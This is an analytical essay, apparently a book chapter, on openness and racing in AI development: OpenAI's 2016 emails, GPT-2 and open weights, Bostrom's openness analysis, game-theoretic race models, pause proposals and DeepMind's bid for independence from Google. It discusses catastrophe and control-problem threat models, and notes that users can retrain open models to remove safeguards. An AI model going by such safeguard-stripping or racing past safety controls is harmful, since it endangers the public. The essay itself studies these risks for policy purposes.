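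Alexander's argument requires the leading developer to be like Dr. Good, careful and well-meaning. Hibbard's better point was that outsiders can't check this if the work is secret. His example was Volkswagen, which used trade secrecy to hide what its emissions software did. He worried most that companies would use AI to manipulate people through conversation, and that they would capture the regulators Alexander trusted to restrain them. He also disagreed with OpenAI's founders, because he expected intelligence to earn money that would buy more intelligence, leaving a few large AIs in charge.

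Bostrom's view was closer to Alexander's. He told Wired in 2016 that if a button could do bad things to the world, you wouldn't want to give it to everyone. This is hard to dispute if one person could use AI to do damage that nobody else could undo. OpenAI's founders were betting that other people with advanced AI could resist anyone who misused it.

Later critics relied less on a hard takeoff. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* pointed out that DeepMind and OpenAI had put at least some resources into safety, while unknown developers using OpenAI's published results might not.

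### The exchange of 2 January 2016

Alexander's essay soon reached OpenAI's founders through someone Musk knew. On 2 January 2016, this person emailed Musk about interviews in which he and Altman had praised open-source AI. The writer said that open-source AI was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the danger, linked to the essay, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

OpenAI published the email in March 2024. *Musk wanted control over OpenAI, emails released by the company allege*, in the Anchorage Daily News, reported that the message appeared to come from Hassabis and that OpenAI later reissued its post to remove his name. If it was Hassabis, he was writing to a competitor who had recently sat on DeepMind's safety board. But his commercial interest would have favored open publication, since Google could make good use of anything OpenAI gave away.

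Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that Sutskever replied 48 minutes later with a fair summary of the essay. He wrote that if a hard takeoff occurred and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build an unsafe AI. He did not dispute either assumption or mention that many AIs might restrain a bad one.

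He said it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. In his view, the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once someone had built it, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

The email, sent three weeks after the launch, shows that two of the founders, including the main funder, were already prepared to give up the kind of openness that Altman had described to Levy. It was a quick message between colleagues, not a considered policy, and none of the others is on record as agreeing or objecting.

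Sutskever's mention of hardware also implies that open code would mainly help those with enough hardware to use it. A rich company or a government could build an advanced AI with it, but someone in a garage could not. On this view, Google, the company OpenAI had set out to counter, would be one of the main beneficiaries if OpenAI published everything.

In March, Brockman gave Wired's fact checker more reassuring answers, which left open the possibility of withholding a dangerous technology. Musk replied "Sounds good" when Brockman sent him the draft.

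Both messages present openness as a short-term approach and shared benefits as the lasting promise, so OpenAI didn't mislead Wired about the general direction. But Sutskever expected OpenAI to become less open, while Brockman described this only as a possibility. Brockman said giving research away was best for the world and left out the benefit to recruitment. He also repeated the hope that many agents with similar capabilities would check one another, which would be harder if OpenAI kept the science to itself.

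In April, after Mark Zuckerberg had dismissed fears about AI as far-fetched, Musk wrote that OpenAI existed to ensure that AI's power was "widely distributed". By July 2017 he was less comfortable with wide distribution. He forwarded an article about China's AI plans to Brockman and Sutskever and warned them that the Chinese would do whatever it took "to obtain what we develop". Altman had originally promised to make OpenAI's work available to everyone, and if OpenAI had kept that promise, the Chinese could have downloaded it.

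The January exchange became important when Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), he complained that the company had turned into a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. OpenAI quoted Sutskever's email and Musk's "Yup" as proof that Musk knew its mission did not require open-sourcing AGI. The quotation ended in an ellipsis just before the words about recruitment.

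The email undermines Musk's complaint, since he had agreed that OpenAI need not share its science. But he was replying to an argument about dangerous AI, and did not clearly agree that OpenAI could keep results secret to protect its business.

### Papers, data and code

Alexander wrote about AI "findings" and "plans", Altman about open source, Sutskever about science, and Hibbard about what companies use AI for. In August 2016 Krakovna argued that decisions about openness should be made separately for different kinds of information. She distinguished technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as a laboratory's goals, its forecasts and the membership of its ethics board.

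Krakovna thought papers and data were safer to share than code, because outsiders would struggle to reconstruct a system from them. A neural network has many settings that its builders adjust by trial and error, and the same method can behave differently on different hardware. Publishing a paper might leave Dr. Good months ahead in the race, while publishing working code would leave him with almost no lead. She thought releasing all the code needed to run an AGI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could start it and it might copy itself across the internet.

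But she also thought it would be a bad idea to release no code, because researchers want recognition and need to check one another's results. She suggested that developers could publish the objective function, the part of a program that defines the system's goal, and withhold the part that achieves it. The public could then judge whether the goal reflected society's values without being able to build the system.

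This proposal has not held up well. A language model's basic objective is to predict the next word, and the public can learn almost nothing from that about how the model will treat them. Its behaviour depends much more on its training data and final weights. Krakovna did not discuss trained weights separately, though they later became the main thing people argued about.

Krakovna's distinction between technical and strategic information has held up better. DeepMind published many technical papers but never named the members of its safety board, although naming them would not have helped anyone build a dangerous AI. The distinction also narrows the disagreement between Alexander and Hibbard. A laboratory could let outside experts check its work without giving the code to Dr. Amoral, just as an inspector could have examined Volkswagen's software without the company sending it to every driver.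 She warned that it would be hard to verify how much a company was sharing, and suggested that the leading companies agree on joint guidelines.

### From GPT-2 to open weights

OpenAI first withheld a major result on safety grounds in February 2019. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 8 million web pages, that could continue a passage of text fairly convincingly. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk, so it published only a paper and a much smaller version of the model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

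In August two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already released a copy of the full model, built from public information with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. As Krakovna expected, withholding the model gave OpenAI a lead, but it lasted only about six months. GPT-2 also turned out not to be very dangerous. The staged release was therefore more useful as practice than as protection, and a laboratory that doesn't try one until it has a truly dangerous model will have had no practice.

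OpenAI then became less open in stages. In 2020 it described its next model, GPT-3, in a detailed paper but did not release the weights, so customers had to use the model through OpenAI's service. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or hardware, citing competition as well as safety. Sutskever had predicted that OpenAI would share less, but he had not given competition as the reason. At OpenAI's launch, Altman had told Levy that the organization, unlike Google, did not have to enrich shareholders.

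In August 2025 OpenAI partly reversed course and released two models called gpt-oss, its first language models since GPT-2 with weights that anyone could download. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and reported that it stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold. This was a sensible way to estimate what a malicious user might do with the model, though OpenAI was judging its own product.

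Open weights are much less than Altman promised in 2015. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Users can run and adapt such a model but can't easily rebuild it.

This helps to explain why Alexander has changed his position. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten, he describes himself as neutral on open-weight models. He explains that in OpenAI's early days he assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had them could become a leading laboratory. He did not know how much would depend on compute and training. People who download a model today can use it but mostly lack the means to build a better one.

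Dr. Good keeps some of his lead even after he publishes, because Dr. Amoral still needs the hardware. Alexander puts the best open models about six months behind the best closed ones, while Mozilla cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. Alexander thinks this lag would give people time to prepare if the closed systems were safe, but says nobody yet knows how to make them safe.

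He is more worried about misuse. Anyone can retrain an open model to remove its restrictions, and no company can take it back. He still opposes spending political effort on a ban, because he expects the first serious attacks to be small enough to survive but alarming enough to make governments act. He admits that he could be wrong about this for biological weapons. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that the first one might come after AI had made such weapons far deadlier.

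In 2026, OpenAI joined more than a hundred companies in signing a letter supporting open-weight AI, but it does not release the weights of its strongest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September that the company's newest model, Astra, could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It said the model needed stronger safeguards, which would be hard to maintain if users could download and retrain it. If open models stay four to six months behind in hacking as well as in general ability, one of them will match Astra between January and March 2027.

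## Bostrom's analysis of openness and racing

Scott Alexander's objection to OpenAI depended on a single scenario, a hard takeoff with a careless developer. Bostrom tried to analyze the question more generally in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, released as a technical report in 2016 and published in the journal Global Policy the following year. He knew of no earlier academic work on the subject. Bostrom thanked all three founders of DeepMind in the report for their comments, so the heads of the laboratory OpenAI most wanted to beat had probably seen the argument before its release.

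Bostrom concluded that openness makes it less likely that one company will own advanced AI, but more likely that whoever develops it first will have skimped on safety.

### Kinds of openness and their short-term effects

A laboratory can share its source code, its scientific findings, its data, its safety techniques, what its systems can do, or what it plans to do with them. Each can be shared to a greater or lesser degree, and Bostrom pointed out that even the most open laboratory of the time could have gone further, for example by installing webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow its meetings. He used "openness" on its own to mean releasing all relevant code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas.

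In the short term, openness spreads existing techniques at very little cost, because any number of people can use an algorithm at once. Over a few years, it also affects how much new research companies do. A company that has to give away its discoveries may spend less on making them, which is the economist Joseph Schumpeter's argument for tolerating some monopoly. But companies still have several incentives to do research. Rivals need time to copy an idea, so the inventor still gets a head start. A company can also give away a program and sell support for it. And young researchers want to publish to show how good they are, so a laboratory that lets them can hire better people.

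Bostrom thought a rule forcing every developer to be open could either speed up AI or slow it down. A single laboratory that chose to be more open would probably speed up progress, especially in theoretical work. He wasn't certain of this either, and cited an economic model in which charitable research drives out so much commercial research that growth falls.

He expected faster progress to be good in the short term. Road accidents killed about 1.2 million people a year, for example, and self-driving vehicles might eventually prevent most of those deaths. He listed autonomous weapons, surveillance and job losses as possible harms, but thought the likely gains were larger. On this timescale he favoured almost any kind of openness, with exceptions such as code for autonomous weapons.

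### Faster progress

Over the long term, Bostrom judged openness by its effects on the control problem and the political problem, which he traced by three routes.

Bostrom argued that openness may bring advanced AI sooner, leaving less time to solve the control problem. He expected safety research to gain less from extra openness than work on making AI more capable, because safety researchers would publish most of their work anyway.

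An earlier superintelligence, if it was safe, might also prevent other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease. Bostrom could not say whether an earlier arrival would make the political problem easier or harder, since that depends on world politics decades ahead. He gave these effects of timing little weight, because slightly more openness would probably not change the arrival date by much.

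### Closer competition

Bostrom was much more worried that openness would leave developers close together as they neared superintelligence. If a laboratory has built a superintelligent system and needs six more months to design and test its controls, a less careful rival will pass it unless its lead is longer than that. A lead also matters if the controls make the system perform worse. A developer far ahead of everyone could run a safe AI that was a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, at least until somebody found better controls, but in a close race it would lose its lead by doing so.

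More competitors also make it more likely that at least one is willing to go ahead without safeguards, and make it harder for all of them to agree to use them. Bostrom thought that losing the option to slow down would be an important setback for efforts to solve the control problem.

A close race could help with the political problem because no single developer is likely to end up with all the power. Bostrom quoted Musk expressing this hope and accepted the basic point. But he didn't think it followed that many powerful parties would be safer than one, because attack may come to require far fewer resources than defence, for example with engineered organisms.

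Bostrom thought it might be better to have what he called a "singleton", a world with one decision-making body at the highest level. A singleton could be a tyranny, but it could also be a democratic world government or any arrangement that let countries reliably settle their largest disputes.

Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep each other in check, as Altman had hoped. He noted that competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them. Openness could also make AIs fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten AIs has a 5 percent chance of a dangerous flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten AIs have one is about one in ten trillion. If all ten run on the same open code and any flaw would be in that code, the chance is 5 percent.

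He was less sure who would gain influence from openness, and illustrated the point with a model that he admitted was too simple to be realistic. Suppose that building an advanced AI takes *k* key ideas, and that each researcher has the same rate *r* of finding any one of them. The chance that a lone researcher finds a given idea within *y* years is *p*, and the chance that a group of *n* researchers does so is *q*:

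$$p = 1 - e^{-ry}, \qquad q = 1 - e^{-rny}$$

The group is then (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to find all *k* ideas.

If *ry* is 0.1, the lone researcher has about a 10 percent chance of finding each idea and a group of ten has about 63 percent. If everyone else has published their ideas, so that only one is missing, the group is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If each side has to find three ideas on its own, the group is about 290 times as likely to succeed. Small organisations therefore have a better chance against big ones when research is open than when it is secret.

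That holds only if ideas are the scarce resource. If hardware is scarce and everyone has the ideas, whoever can buy the most hardware wins, and openness strengthens people who are already rich and powerful. Bostrom did not know in 2016 which would be scarce. Training costs have since risen enormously, so hardware now looks like the tighter limit.

### Wider engagement

Bostrom thought openness would also help with the control problem by letting more people work on it. He thought developers could more easily fool themselves about whether their AI is safe than about whether it works, because they can see when it fails at its task, but a hidden danger may not show up until it is too late. Outside experts could correct this bias. They may also be more willing to work on safety, since it benefits everyone and they have no product to finish.

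Bostrom noted an exception to this argument, since an unusually conscientious laboratory might do worse by letting in less conscientious outsiders. But most laboratories will consider themselves unusually conscientious, which makes the exception a convenient excuse for secrecy.

Wider engagement could also help with the political problem. If laboratories are open about what their systems can do, the public and governments have more time to prepare, and a government can see when it might need to take over a project. Publishing code, however, makes a takeover harder because many others already have the technology.

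Bostrom thought openness could also reduce hostility between developers. Developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to rush, so a firm commitment to sharing might calm the race while also making it closer.

Because of these effects, Bostrom gave different advice for different kinds of openness. He thought laboratories should share safety techniques, as long as this doesn't give away much else, and should generally be open about their goals and how they are run. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects. Whether to share code and science depended on timing. A method developed long before anyone can build dangerous AI will have spread by then even if it isn't published, so a laboratory could publish freely at first and stop later.

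This was essentially the plan Sutskever had described to Musk in January 2016, and Bostrom identified a problem with it. One of the main reasons for openness is to prevent a monopoly on advanced AI, but a laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not credibly committed to sharing the AI that matters most.

### Whether present or future people count

Bostrom's worry about close races depends partly on whose interests matter. If all future generations count equally, human extinction would be so great a loss that reducing the risk even slightly is worth waiting years. But waiting is harder to justify if only people alive today count, because nearly 1 percent of them die each year and a safe superintelligence might have saved many of those people.

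For a rough calculation, assume that a safe superintelligence would save everyone still alive when it arrives and that an unsafe one would kill everyone. If only present people count, a year's delay is worth it only if it cuts the probability of disaster by at least about one percentage point. If future people count equally, a cut of a thousandth of a percentage point could be enough.

A close race also looks better on the present-people view because it makes many people more likely to share in the gains. A civilisation with superintelligence could be so wealthy that even a tiny share would give a person nearly everything they could use. Most people should then care much more about getting some share than about getting a large one.

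Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, took the present-people view much further. He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, and concluded that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan was to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). He had warned in 2016 that a close race would rule out such a pause, so a close race could defeat his plan even if only present people count.

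In a post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he had left out the view that aims to minimise the risk to humanity's future, and that this view would matter to any overall judgement. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless called the paper's support for faster development abhorrent in present circumstances. He was 58 and feared that AI might kill him before he reached 65. Caring only about present people does not automatically favour speed, since an unsafe AI would kill them.

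### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written before OpenAI was founded, presents a mathematical version of the claim that close races are dangerous. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

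Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity", or how much it dislikes losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*, because it has to make up the gap by cutting precautions. The follower therefore has two options:

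- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
- It can cut its own safety to just under *s* − *D* and win, which is worth almost *s* − *D*.

The follower has no reason to cut its safety as long as

$$s(1-e) \ge s - D, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s \le \frac{D}{e}$$

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*. If *D* is larger than *e*, the leader can take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

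For example, let *D* be 0.2. If *e* = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the probability of disaster is 0.8. If *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 0.6. In the second case, the follower gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by losing and at most 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower would get 0.25 by losing and almost 0.3 by overtaking, so it would overtake.

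The formula also connects Bostrom's two arguments about openness. Open code reduces *D*, which makes the winner less safe, but a believable promise to share the benefits reduces *e*, which makes the winner safer. If openness halves both, the winner's safety doesn't change. OpenAI's founders were in effect betting that *e* would fall further than *D*, although none of them put it that way.

Armstrong and colleagues then allowed more teams and varied what the teams know. They spread capabilities evenly between 0 and a maximum μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners, which makes the race safer. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

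| Number of teams | Teams know no one's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, partly because the best two are usually closer together. With these settings, the average gap between them is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

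Knowledge of capabilities also makes the race more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. A team that doesn't know how close its rival is has no special reason to cut corners. The race is always safest when no team knows anything about any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's settings, and knowing everyone's can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little. Bostrom later cited this result as a reason for caution about openness on capabilities.

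In the model's two-team example with *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2. Some experimental evidence supports this effect of falling behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's last move. People playing a laboratory game have much less at stake than a company does, so the experiment only modestly supports the mechanism and doesn't show how large the effect would be among companies.

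### What the model leaves out

Each team in the model chooses once, independently of the others. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could build trust, merge or make agreements, but leave these options out of the calculations. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *AI arms race*, suggested adding a government regulator.

Suppose that a regulator wants the two teams in the example to keep an agreement to take full precautions. If the follower keeps the agreement, it gets 1 − *e*, which is 0 for bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and 0.5 for milder ones (*e* = 0.5). If it cheats, it can win with safety just under 0.8, which is worth 0.8. The regulator therefore needs an expected penalty of at least 0.8 for the bitter rivals but only 0.3 for the milder ones. Sharing the benefits and enforcing rules would work well together, since sharing reduces the penalty needed to prevent cheating.

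The model also omits shared safety research and assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If someone published a technique that halved this reduction, the leader's safety would become 2*D*/*e*, and in the *e* = 1 example the probability of disaster would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. This supports Bostrom's advice to share safety techniques even if a laboratory shares nothing else. Another LessWrong commenter argued that developers may need some safety to make a product that works, in which case the conflict between speed and safety is milder than the model assumes.

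The model also assumes that a disaster harms every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. This assumption is reasonable for human extinction but not for a data leak or a faulty product, where the company responsible suffers most. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead describes a race in which the risk falls on the developer that ignores safety. A developer has more reason to be careful when its mistakes will harm it directly, so the 2013 model probably exaggerates the incentive to neglect safety when the risks are ordinary.

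### Later models

Some results in a 2026 economics paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn), support the older work. The paper studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of disaster rises. If the market is large enough, firms race even when they expect that reaching AGI would leave them worse off. Mergers, limits on resources and the entry of a cautious public developer can all help in some circumstances. OpenAI's founders had wanted it to be something like that cautious developer, though under private control.

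Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that a race to the bottom is more likely when firms' technologies are similar, and open code would tend to make them similar. They also found that firms may wait too long, because each would like a rival to test the market first. This result can't arise in the 2013 model, because its teams never gain by letting another team go first and learning from what happens.

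Other models differ on whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players race however large the catastrophe, because a loss both would suffer cancels out when each compares going first with waiting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, two rival states can each race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. If a catastrophe is bad enough compared with losing the race, both do best by pausing.

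Part of the disagreement is about whether one player's caution lowers the risk. Holding back achieves nothing if the other side will build the same dangerous system anyway, but it can be worthwhile if fewer racers mean less danger. The 2013 model makes restraint harder than it needs to be, because at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and few people would be indifferent between a competitor's victory and human extinction.

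Roussel and colleagues also describe cases in between, in which both states would rather pause together but each fears being the only one to pause. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A country that speeds up because it expects a race may therefore cause one.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, and a firm can move at any speed from 0 to 1. Risk begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and fall at rate β with its rival's. Their main result depends on λ, the rate of disaster during a race:

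- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot keep pace with safety indefinitely.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, they may either race or keep to the pace of safety.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, keeping to the pace of safety is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a rate of 0.9, either outcome is possible, and both firms would prefer the slow one. Neither firm can bring it about just by slowing down, because a rival determined to race will take the lead. But if each firm knows that the other will match its restraint and punish cheating by racing, both can hold back out of self-interest.

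Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, the opposite of their effect in the 2013 model, because a firm can build up a lead in secret before its rival reacts. Knowing that a rival is close tempts a team to cut corners when no agreement is possible, but firms trying to keep an agreement need to know that nobody is cheating. Bostrom's caution about revealing capabilities therefore makes sense only if firms can't cooperate.

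Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) challenges Bostrom most directly. In Gan's example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that best served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

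Gan then supposes that every laboratory immediately publishes its findings about capabilities. No laboratory can get ahead, so none gains by hurrying. Because each laboratory's research also advances a frontier they all share, each takes full account of the danger it adds. The laboratories slow down to the same pace as under the common rule, without a regulator.

This result shows that Bostrom's argument needs an extra assumption. Openness makes a race closer, but a close race is dangerous only if someone can still win it, and nobody can if all research is published instantly and completely. Gan lists ways in which real openness falls short of this. Laboratories that publish late keep a head start, they may do some research in private, and foreign competitors can use what they publish. The laboratories in the model also agree about the danger and have a lot to lose, whereas Bostrom was worried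 about a developer that doesn't take the danger seriously. Such a developer would keep advancing the shared state of the art, and everyone else's openness would help it.

### The open-model lag and the calls to slow down

Bostrom gives the example of a leader that needs six months to finish its safety work. Estimates from 2026 put open models four to six months behind closed ones. That gap looks worrying because, by the end of a six-month pause, anyone could download a model roughly as capable as the one the leader had paused to make safe.

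The lag is still a poor measure of how close the race is. It compares only released models, and the leading companies have better ones they have not released. Few people who download a model can build its successor, so the lag is also little help in predicting who will reach superintelligence first.

The leading closed companies are a more serious problem for Bostrom's argument. OpenAI and others now publish far less than they did in 2016, yet Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all at the frontier, and none has the comfortable lead that he thought would allow a pause. Perhaps they are close because they all started from methods published when research was more open, which would partly support him. But keeping research secret now would not restore the lost lead.

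Bostrom analysed how openness affects a race, but a race also affects how open laboratories are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 is an example of this secrecy. Laboratories in a race may also stop sharing their safety work and allowing public oversight, both of which Bostrom wanted.

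Calls to slow down together have become more common. Roussel and colleagues describe a March 2023 letter, signed by Musk, that asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that the United States would give China an enormous advantage if it stopped alone. The think tank cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

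In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

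Altman, Hassabis and Musk had spent a decade racing one another, so their agreement is some evidence that they feel the pressure the models describe. It is much weaker evidence that they will slow down, because a company gives up little by supporting a joint slowdown until the others agree to one. A slowdown that also held back newcomers would benefit the leaders, but it could still reduce the danger.

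In Gan's model, a voluntary promise to slow down would not last, because each laboratory could gain by speeding up again. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan estimates that requiring every laboratory to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, instead of 5 percent, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. This is a large reduction but far smaller than the common rule achieves, because the laboratories would offset part of the benefit by taking compute from their customers and racing harder.

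A limit on speed would need inspectors who could see what laboratories have built but not yet released. In Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate range, where the firms might either race or hold back, they can keep holding back only if each can detect cheating quickly enough. If a company can work on a new model in secret for too long, the threat of a response from its rivals no longer deters it, and the agreement fails even though both sides would prefer to keep it.

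## DeepMind's attempt to win independence from Google

DeepMind's founders had sold their company on the understanding that Google would not control AGI alone, but their contract covered only AGI, which did not yet exist. In 2015 they began to negotiate over control of DeepMind itself. They called the effort Project Mario, and over about six years it produced at least four designs for a more independent laboratory, none of which took effect.

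Most of the detail, including the code name, board seats and sums of money, comes from Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Neither company has published a draft agreement, so outsiders can't check finer points such as who would have appointed the independent directors.

### A nine-seat board under Alphabet

On 10 August 2015, four days before the SpaceX meeting, Google announced that it would become one part of a new parent company, Alphabet. Ventures far from Google's main business would become separate companies. DeepMind's founders took the opportunity to propose spinning DeepMind out as an Alphabet company, with a board of three directors from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent members.

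Five votes would have carried a decision, so neither Alphabet nor DeepMind could have forced anything through alone. In a dispute, each would have needed two of the independents. Alphabet would have given up a lot of power, since as owner it could decide nearly everything. But when Alphabet and DeepMind agreed, they could have outvoted the independents six to three, so the public could have relied on the independents only when the other two disagreed.

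Much would also have depended on who chose the independents. Suppose that each one sides with DeepMind with probability *p*, regardless of how the others vote. DeepMind then wins a dispute with probability

$$p^2(3-2p)$$

which is 78 percent if *p* is 0.7. If Alphabet can pick just one of the three, and that director always votes its way, DeepMind needs both of the others. Its chance falls to *p*², or 49 percent.

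Under English company law, shareholders with a majority of the votes can dismiss a director, and those with three quarters can rewrite the company's articles. As the owner, Alphabet would have had all the votes, so the 3-3-3 board would have been secure only if Alphabet had also signed away those rights.

### The plan to walk away

The founders also prepared to leave Google. Their plan relied on $5 billion in pledges from outside investors, including $1 billion from Reid Hoffman. Hoffman had backed OpenAI soon after the SpaceX meeting, so either he and Hassabis had reconciled or DeepMind could not be selective about its investors.

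A new laboratory would have answered to its founders and backers, not to Google, but it would have started with very little. Google owned DeepMind, which held the staff contracts, code and patents, so the founders could have taken only the people willing to resign. Even those people might have been delayed, because English courts will enforce a reasonable clause that stops an employee from joining a competitor for some months.

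The money might not have lasted long either. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017. It lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021). At the 2019 rate, $5 billion would have covered seven and a half years of losses. If losses had kept growing by 30 percent a year, as they did between 2017 and 2019, the money would have run out in less than four years. An independent laboratory would also have lost its income from other Alphabet companies, which was £54 million in 2017, according to Hodson.

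DeepMind's backers might also have paid less than they pledged. OpenAI announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015 and received around $135 million. If DeepMind's backers had paid the same proportion, it would have had about $675 million, roughly enough to cover one year's losses.

### Research without the products

Another design would have separated DeepMind's research from the applied work that turned it into products. In theory, this would have given each side what it cared about most, because Google could have kept the products while the researchers ran their own laboratory and had more say over any AGI it produced.

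Such a line is hard to maintain because general learning methods move from research into products. In 2016 DeepMind's researchers published WaveNet, a network that generates speech, and a year later Google was using a version of it for the voice of its digital assistant. Somebody would have had to decide when WaveNet stopped being research. Making the same decision about AGI would have reopened the whole dispute over who should control it.

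Google absorbed one of DeepMind's applied teams, the health division, in a move it announced in November 2018. DeepMind's researchers got no legal independence in return.

### The global interest company

The most ambitious design was the global interest company, which would have had a public-interest charter and no shareholders to take the profits. Google would have given it $15 billion over ten years.

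Suleyman described the plan in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. DeepMind would have become a company "limited by guarantee", a form common among British charities, in which members own no shares and promise to pay only a small sum if the organisation fails. A board of independent trustees would have guarded its mission, while a separate group of directors ran the company day to day. Alphabet would have received an exclusive licence to the technology, and DeepMind would have spent much of its profit on public projects such as carbon capture and nuclear fusion.

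Alphabet would therefore have given up the power to sell DeepMind, dismiss its directors or take its profits. It could still have used the technology and, as the main funder, would have kept considerable informal influence. The arrangement dealt with the weakness of the 3-3-3 board, since no shareholder could have overruled the trustees. But it did not settle who would choose the trustees, and the members of such a company still have votes.

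The exclusive licence also limited what the plan could do about concentration, because Google's competitors would have had no more access to DeepMind's technology than before. People outside Google would have gained a say in how DeepMind used its inventions, which would matter a great deal for AGI but little for a better search engine.

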